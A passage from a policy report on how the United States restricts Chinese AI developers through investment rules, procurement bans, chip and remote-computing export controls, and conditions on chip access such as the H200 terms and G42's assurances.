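| Raised from convertible bonds | – | About $3 billion |

Investors ordered more shares than were available in the July sale. The Standard, citing Bloomberg, reports that about 80 percent went to the 20 largest buyers, and that long-only funds (which do not bet on falling prices), sovereign wealth funds and existing shareholders took part. According to TMTPost's *智谱：完成配售新H股及发行201.4亿元零息可换股债券* (2026), the company disclosed in its filing on the September sale only that at least six independent investors bought the shares. Neither account names a buyer, so it is unclear whether any were American.

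The outbound investment rules would have let Americans buy shares in Zhipu's listing. In December 2025, weeks before the listing, the Treasury confirmed that the exception for public securities covers new shares identical to those already trading. Cleary Gottlieb reports that it also covers shares that an investor agrees to buy before a listing but receives afterwards, and convertible bonds that convert into publicly traded shares and give no unusual rights.

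The sales show no clear cost from being on the Entity List. Zhipu's 13 percent discount in July was slightly smaller than the 15 percent that the chip designer Iluvatar CoreX offered in the same week. Investors paid slightly more than face value for the bonds, which pay no interest but include the right to convert them into shares.

Zhipu's shares rose when it launched the July sale (Cao, 2026, *Shares soar as Zhipu AI and Iluvatar CoreX launch secondary placements*), but fell by as much as 10.5 percent on the September sale (Yicai Global, 2026, *Z.AI’s Shares Sink on Plan to Raise USD5 Billion From Private Placement*). The fall took them roughly to the price of the new shares, as often happens when a company sells at a discount. The new shares were priced 55 percent lower than those sold in July. Zhipu was on the Entity List throughout, so being on the list cannot alone explain the fall.

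The listing could still have had a moderate cost. If it had added one percentage point to the July discount, Zhipu would have lost about $46 million, but a comparison with a single chip designer could not detect that. Investors may also have marked the shares down long before the sale because Zhipu has trouble buying American chips. Measuring this would require a comparison with a group of similar developers that BIS had not listed.

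Other Chinese companies found Hong Kong a good place to raise money in 2026. Kommersant's *Китайская Z.AI привлекла $5 млрд от продажи акций и конвертируемых облигаций* (2026) reports that Alibaba planned in August to sell about $10.2 billion of shares there to pay for AI infrastructure. It also reports strong demand from South Korean retail investors, who bought $507 million of Hong Kong-listed shares in less than eight weeks early in the year.

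Zhipu's bonds may give Washington more leverage than its shares. They are denominated in yuan but settle in dollars, so unless investors convert them into shares, Zhipu will need about $3 billion in September 2027. Blocking sanctions would stop it from paying through New York. In July 2026, Treasury Secretary Bessent warned that such sanctions were possible against Chinese developers that copy American models by training on their output, according to Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026). Zhipu might still be able to pay some bondholders through Hong Kong's dollar payment system if banks there accepted the risk.

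### Expertise, oversight and Chinese money

The exception for public shares makes more sense if the aim is to withhold expertise rather than cash. The US Treasury argues that American investors also bring management help, contacts, prestige, and access to talent, markets and further funding. A venture capitalist on a start-up's board can provide all of these, whereas a pension fund that buys shares on an exchange provides little besides money.

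Foreign investors may also provide some oversight. A shareholder with a board seat can ask where the company gets its chips and how it tests its models, and can object before a decision is final. The American rules discourage this, because an investor who takes a board seat in a listed developer loses the exception. But a foreigner with one seat could do little if the Chinese government disagreed, and the Treasury is concerned that Beijing can compel companies to hand over technology. Public disclosure is a more dependable benefit, and Hong Kong's listing rules require it whether or not Americans invest.

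The usual objection to restricting investment is that Chinese state funds, banks and technology groups will replace the American money, which is probably right for large developers. The biggest have their own revenue, and Zhipu could turn to sovereign wealth funds and other investors. American rules do not bind non-American investors, and Europe has been slower to act. Cleary Gottlieb reports that in January 2025 the European Commission asked member states only to review their companies' investments abroad in chips, quantum technology and AI.

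The reply is weaker for start-ups. A Chinese state fund can match the $30 million from California, but it may know less about selling software to foreign companies. It may also want something in return, such as an office in a particular city. Still, China has its own experienced technology investors, including MiraclePlus, so a ban on American venture capital would probably slow some start-ups without stopping many.

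### Loans and leases for data centres abroad

A developer can avoid raising much of this capital by leasing a data centre in another country. The operator then pays for the building and servers, usually with its shareholders' money and loans from commercial banks or private credit funds. Lenders are more willing to lend if a tenant has already signed a long lease. It is uncertain how much of the lending for data centres used by Chinese developers comes from American institutions.

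The US investment rules mostly do not cover this lending. They exclude ordinary loans, even those secured by shares, although seizing the shares after a default can count as an investment. The COINS Act also lists bank lending among its exceptions. If a Malaysian company with no Chinese owners runs the data centre, an American fund can usually buy part of that company too. The fund would have to be more careful with a Chinese-owned operator, because the rules ban investment in Chinese companies that install sufficiently powerful supercomputers.

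Lenders that finance servers are still subject to General Prohibition 10. Blocking sanctions on a tenant would also make its lease nearly worthless as collateral, because many banks would refuse to handle the rent.

A lender has the most influence before it pays out the loan, when it can require the operator to identify its tenants and follow export rules. Once the lender has paid for the building, it depends on the tenant's rent for repayment and loses money if the tenant has to leave. A government that wanted to use loans as leverage would therefore do better to set its terms before construction.

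### Removing DeepSeek from federal systems

Governments can stop buying a developer's products without regulating anyone else. On 20 October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security published an order that excludes DeepSeek from the computer systems and purchases of federal civilian agencies. Secretary Markwayne Mullin had issued it on 24 July, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026). The order covers DeepSeek's own products and other companies' products that use its technology. The Defense Department and the Director of National Intelligence have issued parallel orders, which Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) describes as narrower.

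Many federal contractors must also check whether they or their subcontractors use DeepSeek products. According to Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026), contractors with the relevant clause in their contracts must make a reasonable inquiry and report any DeepSeek product within three business days of finding it. They may not supply these products to civilian agencies or use them to carry out the agencies' contracts.

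Suppose a software company uses a coding assistant that someone else built on a DeepSeek model. If its engineers use the assistant to write software for a civilian agency, the company has to report it and stop. If they use it only on a video game for the public, the clause as Legal 500 describes it would not apply. Steptoe reads the order more broadly, as requiring vendors to keep DeepSeek out of their own operations and systems. Many contractors may drop DeepSeek because keeping two sets of tools apart would cost more than switching to another model.

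Private companies and individuals without federal contracts may continue to use DeepSeek (The Korea Times, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, 2026). Many of them do not need to buy anything from the company, because it publishes its models for anyone to download. DeepSeek loses no revenue when a business stops running a downloaded copy on its own servers, whereas a developer that charges for every use of a closed model would lose income with each customer that left.

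Free downloads also make exclusion harder to enforce. There may be no invoice or seller, and a subcontractor may not know which model its software supplier started from. Some of the security concerns do not apply to downloaded copies. For example, the data collection described in CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* occurs when people use models that DeepSeek hosts.

The order could still hurt DeepSeek indirectly. Steptoe expects some Western companies to stop building on DeepSeek's models, which would leave it with fewer outside programmers making tools for those models and fewer users who might later pay for its hosted service. But the direct loss of sales is probably small, since some agencies had already blocked DeepSeek on their own.

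The order also gives DeepSeek little reason to change its behaviour. The secretary must review it every year, and companies can challenge such orders in a federal appeals court, according to Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion And Removal Order Against Acronis AG* (2025). DeepSeek could fix the security flaws that researchers found in its iPhone app, but one of the order's main grounds is that Chinese laws let the government demand the company's data, and DeepSeek cannot change those laws.

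## Controlling chips, chipmaking tools and rented computing

A developer that has lost foreign investors and customers can still train models if it has chips. The United States began restricting China's access to AI chips in October 2022. It later extended the controls to memory and more chipmaking machines, and in November 2026 to rented chips. Factories in other countries make most of these goods, so the controls rely on a rule that treats some foreign products much like American exports.

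### One chip made in Taiwan

Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* notes that the foreign direct product rule can cover a good that contains no American parts and never enters the United States. The factory's use of American technology, software or equipment can be enough for the rule to apply.

Suppose a company in Shanghai designs an AI chip and asks TSMC to make it in Taiwan.

1. The designer uses software from Synopsys, and TSMC's factory uses machines from Applied Materials. Either link to American technology can bring the chip under the rule.
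2. The rule covers only certain products, but this chip is powerful enough to count as an advanced AI chip.
3. The version of the rule for advanced chips applies worldwide, so US controls cover the chip wherever TSMC sends it.
4. The buyer has its headquarters in China, so TSMC needs a licence from BIS. It would also need one to deliver the chip to the buyer's subsidiary in Singapore.
5. If a Taiwanese company builds the chip into a server, US controls still apply, according to National Law Review.

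In December 2024 BIS added two versions of the rule for chipmaking machines. They can cover a foreign machine that contains even one American chip, and BIS tells exporters to presume that every foreign chipmaking machine contains one. One version restricts a short list of machines for all of China. The other restricts nearly all the rest, but only for factories BIS has listed for their role in advanced chip production.

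These rules give BIS a legal claim over much of what ASML, Tokyo Electron, Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC sell, but much less practical control. BIS cannot search a factory in Taiwan or South Korea without the local government's help. It could cut TSMC off from American tools, but this would also stop production of Nvidia's chips. Allied governments have their own customs officers and licensing laws, and can restrict machines that the American rules don't cover.

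Lithography shows how much this cooperation matters. In 2019 the United States persuaded the Dutch government to keep ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines out of China, and that ban has held. The two governments did not impose a countrywide ban on the older deep ultraviolet machines. China's share of ASML's sales of those machines rose from 26 percent in 2022 to 70 percent in 2024, according to a 2026 report by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party.

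### What Chinese companies can still buy

| Item | US and allied restrictions, December 2026 | Chinese substitute |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | No sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips; case-by-case licences for the older H200; weaker chips such as the L20 allowed | Huawei's Ascend 910C, roughly comparable to the H100 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Licence required since December 2024 | CXMT, the main Chinese memory maker, had not reached mass production by the time of the committee's report |
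| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | No sales | No production machine |
| Deep ultraviolet lithography | Restricted for some factories only | Chinese machines lag behind ASML's |
| Foundry service | Foundries must presume that advanced chips are restricted AI chips | SMIC, with older technology |

Since January 2026, BIS has considered applications to sell Nvidia's H200 chip to China, and the House committee reported that Beijing had approved purchases that could exceed 400,000 chips. But Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) found that Nvidia had not sold any H200s there by mid-May because the Chinese authorities objected.

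Factory-by-factory restrictions on chipmaking machines can come too late. The committee describes a Shanghai plant, run by Huali Microelectronics, that is preparing an advanced production line but is not on the Entity List. By the time the United States and its allies agree to restrict the plant, it may already have all the machines it needs.

Chipmaking machines also need parts, repairs and software updates for as long as they run. Chinese factories have used second-hand components and independent engineers to upgrade older ASML machines well enough to keep making chips for smartphones and AI. American officials have trouble checking on this because visits need Chinese permission, can take weeks or months to arrange, and are escorted. The committee supports the MATCH Act, a bill that would make it a violation to service controlled machines in China's advanced factories, even if the machines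 were sold legally. The bill would also extend the controls on key machines to all of China.

Foundries depend on what chip designers tell them. TSMC made nearly three million chip dies for Sophgo, a Chinese designer that passed them to Huawei. In January 2025, BIS told foundries to presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip unless they can show otherwise. One way was to confirm that the chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. The committee objected that a chip just below that number could still exceed American performance limits.

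The November 2026 rule removes two of these ways out for designers from China and several other groups of countries, so they generally need BIS's approval or authorisation. The rule also affects some friendly countries. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), Israeli designers cannot qualify as authorised, so any that lack BIS's approval face immediate disruption.

Chinese substitutes are improving, but estimates of how fast differ widely. Brookings points to DeepSeek's V4 model, which runs well on Huawei's chips, and to a new Huawei design that stacks circuits instead of shrinking them. Huawei expects the design to match TSMC's most advanced planned technology by 2031, but this is the manufacturer's own five-year forecast and doesn't cover how many chips it could make. Technology analyst Paul Triolo says in *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced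 semi-conductor chips* (Pak, 2026) that Chinese developers still prefer Nvidia, but domestic chipmakers could start to catch up with demand in 2027.

### The rule on remote access

Until November 2026, a Chinese developer that could not buy a Blackwell chip could often rent one in a neighbouring country. Alibaba reportedly trained its latest Qwen models in South-East Asia. ByteDance reportedly arranged to use about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia through a company called Aolani Cloud, at a cost of more than $2.5 billion. Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, citing the White House, says in an interview in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use* that Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia servers in Thailand.

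On 16 November 2026 BIS released an interim rule against this, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, which took effect three days later. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. Unusually, BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it.

The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips or servers to a data centre outside the United States if the supplier knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to certain companies. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau, China or one of 21 other countries under US arms embargoes, including Russia and Iran. BIS will consider each application individually.

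Several details make the limit harder to avoid:

- BIS adds up the computing that all such companies receive at a data centre. Ten Chinese customers with 80 H100s each would exceed the limit together.
- It also counts linked data centres as one. These are centres that share workloads over a network and operate as a single system, even if they are far apart.
- The rule covers indirect access. Jones Day explains that it also applies if someone else uses the computing to train or supply models for a Chinese company.
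- A change of use counts as a new transfer. If a Malaysian operator bought its chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese developer, the operator itself needs a licence.

Splitting work between unconnected data centres could still keep each one below the limit. This would suit answering users' questions, since separate machines can handle separate requests. It would be much harder for training, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, and connecting the centres to allow this would probably make them count as linked.

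### How much computing the limit allows

TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 15,832.

758 × 15,832 = 12,000,656

So it takes 758 H100s to exceed the limit. National Law Review calculates that 223 of the newer B300 chips also exceed it, as do four of Nvidia's 72-chip GB300 racks.

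Chips never run at full speed throughout a training run. If the 758 H100s average 40 percent of their maximum, they perform this many operations in a year of 31.5 million seconds:

758 × (989.5 × 10¹²) × 0.4 × (31.5 × 10⁶) ≈ 9.5 × 10²⁴

Developers of today's leading models do not publish how much computing they used, so any comparison has to rely on older models. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. A cluster at the limit could supply that in about five months. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took roughly 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which would take the same cluster more than 50 years. The limit therefore allows research and the training of small or very efficient models, but not training runs as large as the biggest American ones.

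It would stop the largest known rental deals unless BIS licensed them. The 36,000 chips that ByteDance reportedly arranged to use in Malaysia add up to about 1.3 billion TPP, or 108 times the limit.

The limit is also based on the number of chips rented, regardless of how long they are used. A supplier would need a licence to rent a developer 5,000 H100s for one month, although this would provide less computing than 750 H100s rented for a year.

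### Checking the customer's customers

A company that sells servers to a data centre now has to find out who will use them. BIS expects the seller to obtain, and be able to produce, the results of the data centre's checks on its customers. Those checks have to show whether anyone in China or another covered country owns or controls a customer, directly or indirectly. BIS wants to stop developers from using spin-offs or reorganisations to avoid the rule.

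If the data centre operator refuses to answer, or cannot, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use. The seller has to resolve the doubt before it delivers. This is stricter than the rule for banks under General Prohibition 10, where BIS has to prove knowledge. A seller can also insist on an answer more easily than a New York correspondent bank can, because the operator wants the seller's servers.

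That advantage shrinks once the servers arrive. The seller must tell the buyer that a later change of use may need a licence, but it has few ways to check who logs in two years later. The seller also depends on the data centre's honesty, and a Chinese developer could use a front company registered to someone else. Fedasiuk thinks compliance could be as simple as collecting basic customer information. That may be true for a large cloud company with well-known customers, but a small operator that rents to resellers may have no contact with the real user.

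### Recommender systems and existing contracts

The licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as software that chooses which videos or products to show someone. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the supplier must report the arrangement to BIS, and the system may only rank, filter or suggest, not generate new content.

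This matters most to companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba, which run both recommender systems and language models. A cluster that recommended videos during the day and trained a chatbot at night would not qualify. But BIS may struggle to detect this, because the same chips can do both jobs and the data centre's operator may see only how busy they are.

Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". This gives operators a strong reason to comply if they plan to buy more chips, but less reason if they are content with the equipment they have.

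### The five countries

The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. BIS considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. Fedasiuk describes the four Asian countries as hubs for shipping chips to China or renting them to Chinese developers. He found Brazil's inclusion more surprising, but notes that it has looser rules on disclosing who operates a business.

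Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt from this licence if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports on the parties, products and quantities. The exemption does not apply if they serve Chinese customers above the 12 million limit. For example, a Microsoft data centre in Malaysia would not need a licence to receive chips for its American and Malaysian customers, but would need one to provide 1,000 H100s to Alibaba.

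The exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones, which may have to wait for BIS to decide before expanding. BIS can add more countries to the list. It also threatens import restrictions and tighter licensing for countries that tolerate evasion, so the rule pressures governments as well as companies.

The new rule formally ends the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025 and BIS never enforced. The Diffusion Rule would have divided countries into tiers and controlled the export of some trained models. It would also have required licences for AI chips worldwide, but let a customer import up to 26.9 million TPP a year without one. The new limit is less than half that, but applies only to computing for companies from the covered countries.

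### May BIS regulate a service?

BIS has authority over exports, re-exports and transfers of goods, software and technology. When a Chinese developer rents a server in Malaysia, the server stays there and the developer receives only the results of its calculations. In 2009 BIS advised that providing computing capacity this way did not fall under the export rules, and confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Wiley.

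BIS has also acted as if it needed a new law to restrict access to chips through cloud computing. It supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it that power but has not passed. WilmerHale sees this history as a reason to doubt that BIS has the authority for every part of the rule.

BIS calls the rule "a logical extension of existing controls". The agency claims to regulate the chip, not the rental contract, and argues that using the chip for a prohibited purpose amounts to transferring it. This argument seems convincing for new sales, since export rules have long restricted goods according to their intended use. It is less convincing for an operator that lawfully bought its chips years ago and has only accepted a new customer. Such an operator might have a good case in court, but could be reluctant to sue the agency that decides whether it may buy more chips.

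An October 2023 rule required a licence to send advanced chips to most third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS now says that the rule already covered chips in a foreign data centre if a Chinese company used more than half of the centre's computing, and that suppliers who broke the rule should report themselves.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls these assertions significant but contestable, and there is good reason to doubt them. The words "for an entity" can be read as BIS reads them, but National Law Review notes that the 2023 rule did not expressly say they included renting out a chip's computing power. In May 2025 BIS described providing chips to train models for Chinese companies as a warning sign of possible military or weapons use, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues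 Compliance Guidance* reports. BIS did not say that such rentals were generally illegal. The House committee, which wanted a ban, wrote in 2026 that restrictions on cloud access to these chips did not exist.

The claim could still be useful to BIS, because a data-centre company that fears a penalty for old contracts may drop its Chinese customers sooner, whether or not BIS would win in court. But a company that reports itself would be admitting to conduct that a court might later find lawful.

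### Data centres inside the United States

The rule does not cover data centres in the United States, because chips installed there have never left the country. A Chinese developer can therefore rent more than 758 H100s in Virginia without a licence under this rule, although other restrictions may apply to particular customers. This is a large gap, since the United States has most of the world's AI computing.

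The House committee recommended closing this gap by regulating American cloud providers directly. One argument for leaving it open is that if Chinese developers rented from a few large American companies, the United States could see which customers used the most computing and cut them off quickly. But it would get this benefit only if it required the companies to check their customers and report on them, which the new rule does not do for domestic data centres. Meanwhile, American computing would help Chinese developers train better models.

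Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, estimates how such an approach would affect the United States' lead over China in available computing. If the United States sends Chinese demand through large American cloud companies, its lead falls from a peak of seven times in 2027 to between three and five times in 2030. If it instead enforces the rental rule, stops smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences, its lead in 2027 is twelve times rather than six. By 2030 the lead could be five to seventeen times, depending mostly on how many chips China can make. These figures cover several measures together, so they do not isolate the rental rule's effect.

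Brookings argued in June 2026 that Chinese companies' reported use of offshore chips was too small to prove real dependence, but the ByteDance project in Malaysia suggests otherwise. Its 36,000 chips have as much computing power as about 82,000 H100s, or 9 percent of Epoch AI's forecast for Huawei's entire 2026 output. Fedasiuk also cites research that found nearly every leading Chinese model was trained on the most advanced chips, though some of those chips may have been smuggled rather than rented.

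### Malaysia, Singapore, Nvidia and Beijing

Malaysia began tightening its own rules before the United States acted. Since July 2025 it has required permits for high-performance American AI chips entering or leaving the country. One analyst quoted in Wong's *Malaysia Tightens Rules on Movement of U.S.-Made AI Chips* saw this as an attempt to avoid American controls. In the week before the new American rule, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). These measures did not keep Malaysia off the list, but the disclosures could help its companies obtain licences, because BIS considers how well each country enforces export controls.

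Singapore has a lot of business at stake. Fedasiuk says it accounted for nearly 20 percent of Nvidia's revenue in 2025, although no major AI developer has its headquarters there. Some of those chips may have been meant for use elsewhere, since a company can place an order in Singapore and have the goods delivered to another country.

Nvidia had long opposed tighter controls. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that they would speed up China's move to its own chips and that the United States would do better to keep China dependent on American ones. Huang resigned the week before the rule, over a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American computing to Chinese customers. Fedasiuk believes the episode made the government more willing to act.

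The rule came out just before President Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. Fedasiuk thinks Beijing should find it awkward to retaliate, because it denies that Chinese developers depend on foreign computing. Beijing may also see some benefit in the controls. Haishi Li, an economist at Hong Kong University, told Pak that they would raise costs and slow innovation at Chinese AI companies but leave Chinese chipmakers with the whole domestic market. China's refusal to let its companies buy the H200 suggests it is willing to accept some of that harm.

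### Chips or banks?

A government that wants to put pressure on a foreign developer can restrict its computing, its payments or both.

| | Chips, tools and rented computing | Banks and dollar payments |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Follows American-linked goods worldwide, whatever the currency | Covers dollar payments for anything, plus foreign banks that fear losing dollars |
| Speed | Months for rented chips; years for chips already in China and for tools | Hours or days for a payment; weeks for a threat to spread among banks |
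| Side effects | Lost sales, delays for lawful data centres, more demand for Chinese chips | Lost accounts for lawful customers, disruption to unrelated trade |
| Main way around it | Smuggling, front companies, data centres in the United States | Renminbi, small banks, trading companies |

Controls on chips affect a developer's work more directly than controls on banks do. If a developer pays for Nvidia servers in renminbi, the payment may never pass through an American bank, but the servers still need a licence. Controls on banks affect more of the rest of its business, including salaries, rent and foreign sales. Neither has much effect on a developer that buys Huawei chips with a loan from a Chinese bank. BIS claims authority over some of those chips, but it has no practical way to stop their sale inside China.

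Financial restrictions can take effect much faster than controls on chips or rented computing. A New York bank can block a payment as soon as it recognises a sanctioned name, and Turkish banks stopped handling Russian payments the same month the United States threatened them. The rule on rented computing gives existing providers three months to comply. A ban on chip sales takes even longer to have an effect, because the developer falls behind only as its existing chips age.

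The side effects of chip controls fall mostly on companies in the AI industry, such as Nvidia, Israeli chip designers and data-centre operators in Malaysia. Pressure on banks can cut off customers who have nothing to do with AI, as happened to unsanctioned banks and their clients in Belarus and Kyrgyzstan. But a government can usually restore a bank's access to dollars faster than it can win back a market for chips. Once Chinese developers have rewritten their software for Huawei's chips, they may not return to American ones even if the United States lifts its controls.

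## Attaching security and safety conditions to access

Instead of refusing a developer chips, computing or payments outright, a government can offer them on conditions.

### What a workable condition needs

Suppose BIS lets a developer rent 2,000 chips as long as its models "cause no harm". The developer cannot control what every user does with a model, and no inspector could say whether it had complied. BIS would do better to require the developer to report any theft of its model weights within three days. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model.)

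A workable condition meets four requirements:

- The developer controls the conduct in question.
- An outsider can get evidence of that conduct without relying on the developer's word.
- The penalty fits the breach. A developer that would lose all its chips over a late report has a reason to hide its mistakes.
- The developer believes that access will continue if it complies, and return if it puts a breach right.

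The last requirement limits how much a government can ask for. If losing access would cost a developer $100 million, and the developer thinks it has only a 60 percent chance of keeping access if it complies, it should spend no more than $60 million on complying.

Conditions on access can cover use and resale, security, and safety. Limits on use and resale keep chips away from armies, weapons programmes and blacklisted companies. Security terms protect the chips and model weights from theft. Safety duties might require a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities, report serious incidents or pause training. Security terms cannot replace safety duties, because a developer could guard its chips perfectly and still train a dangerous model on them.

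### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration hoped that countries uncommitted to either the United States or China would accept conditions in return for better technology, according to CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*. The administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS never enforced and has since repealed, would have applied this approach to most of the world.

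The rule offered large data-centre companies a status called validated end user. Hughes Hubbard & Reed calculated in *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) that a company from a middle-tier country such as India or Poland could use this status to obtain more than six times the computing power otherwise allowed for its whole country. In return, the company had to review its compliance programme and its business with arms-embargoed countries.

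Companies from the United States and its closest partners could apply for a broader version that limited where they could put their chips. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), a company had to keep at least 75 percent of its controlled chips in the United States and partner countries, and could put no more than 7 percent in any one country elsewhere. A company with 100,000 controlled chips could have put up to 25,000 outside those countries, but no more than 7,000 of them in Brazil, for example.

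The rule also protected model weights. Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) explains that exporting the unpublished weights of a model trained with 10²⁶ or more operations would have needed a licence, which BIS would normally have refused outside the United States and 18 partners. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, summarised the aim as giving access to those who accepted "safety and security mitigations", but the duties were about security.

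### The terms for selling H200s to China

The baseline security duties for validated companies were due to begin on 15 January 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). On that same day, BIS instead began considering sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lists nine certifications that an exporter must supply. Several of them concern the buyer:

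- The chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons use, and no blacklisted party will get remote access to them.
- The buyer describes how it checks its own customers, and the exporter describes the physical security at the buyer's site.
- BIS receives a list of intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.
- If the buyer rents out computing, neither it nor its customers will pass on weights trained on the chips to anyone not named on the licence, unless BIS agrees.

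Read literally, the term on weights would stop a customer of Alibaba's cloud from publishing a model it had trained on licensed H200s. Several Chinese developers release their models by publishing the weights, so this is one of the more demanding terms. Compliance is also nearly impossible to check, because one cannot tell from a published model which chips it was trained on.

Other terms depend on the American market rather than on how the buyer behaves. The exporter must show that sales to China will not delay American orders, and that China will receive no more than half as much computing from these chips as American customers have. A Chinese developer could follow every rule on its own conduct and still get no chips because American demand was weak.

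The terms rely heavily on the exporter's paperwork, though BIS says it will routinely confirm the certifications using whatever methods it considers appropriate. Saif Khan, a former White House official quoted in The News International's *US formally approves Nvidia H200 chip exports to China*, expected BIS to struggle to enforce the checks on cloud customers.

BIS had little time to try attaching security and safety conditions to chip sales. It cleared ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family in the quarter to 25 October 2026, and then stopped shipping them. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Chinese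 permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia gave no reason for stopping, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

### G42's assurances

G42, a state-backed AI group in Abu Dhabi, has promised American officials more access to its operations than the Chinese buyers have. Its assurances date from April 2024, when Microsoft and G42 announced a $1.5 billion partnership built on an agreement between the US and UAE governments, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*.

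G42 runs its licensed chips inside what it calls a Regulated Technology Environment, where it screens staff, restricts physical and remote access, logs activity and keeps regulated equipment separate. In February 2026 G42 announced that it also intended to provide continuous evidence of where its chips were and who was using them, and to track computing cryptographically. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, called this a voluntary pilot that could let American policymakers see whether anyone was misusing the chips (Combs (2026), in *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*). The plan set no penalty if G42 failed to carry it out.

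In July 2026 BIS let G42 and its cloud company, Core42, receive advanced chips without a licence. Core42's chief executive said its controls would stay in place, Combs (2026) reported in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*. The approval expires on 6 April 2027. By then the two companies must "become U.S. companies" or apply again, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026).

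Nobody outside the government seems to know what this condition requires. Export-control specialists consulted for EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) could not say whether G42 would have to incorporate in an American state, sell a majority stake or just put its most sensitive business under a separate American board. A workable condition must be something the company can control and outsiders can check. G42 controls its own corporate structure, but outsiders cannot check compliance with a term that BIS has not defined.

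| | AI Diffusion Rule | H200 sales to China | G42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use and resale | Limits on where companies could put chips | No military or blacklisted users; list of remote users | Authorised users only |
| Chips and weights | Baseline security duties; licences for weights | Site security; no transfer of weights to undisclosed users | Screened staff, restricted access, logs |
| Safety duties | None | None | None |
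| Main evidence | Reports to BIS | Exporter's certificates | G42's own monitoring, with planned access for US officials |
| Outcome | Never enforced | Nvidia stopped shipping in 2026 | Approval expires in April 2027 |

### Has any government enforced a safety duty?

No government appears to have withheld chips, computing or finance from a foreign developer until the developer tested a model, reported an incident or paused training. The H200 rule requires an independent laboratory to test every shipment, but the laboratory checks a sample of chips for speed and memory and does not examine any AI models.

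The European Union attaches safety duties to market access. Under its AI Act, developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties also apply to foreign developers that offer such models in the EU. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that regulators still depend on developers to report their own computing. A fine or ban on a foreign developer that ignored these duties would show how enforceable they are.

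Italy has shown that conditions on access can work, though its conditions concerned privacy. In March 2023 its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. The authority then published its demands, including clearer privacy notices, a way for people to object to the use of their data, and an age check. OpenAI made changes, and the service returned about four weeks after the order. The demands were specific, and anyone could see most of the changes on the website. It would be much harder for outsiders to check whether a developer had met a duty to test a model for dangerous abilities.

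### Ten ways to check

Avellar and Grunewald's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) is the most practical guide to verification. They chose ten methods that BIS, exporters or independent auditors could put in place within about a year. The ratings below are their judgements and are not based on trials.

| Method | What it shows | Readiness | Effectiveness | Main cost or weakness |
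|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | A sample of chips went to the declared buyer | Relatively established | Low | Forged papers |
| On-site inspection | Which chips are there that day | Established | High | Staff time and travel |
| Fixed cameras | Chips remain in view | Relatively established | Medium | Cheaper than visits; faked video |
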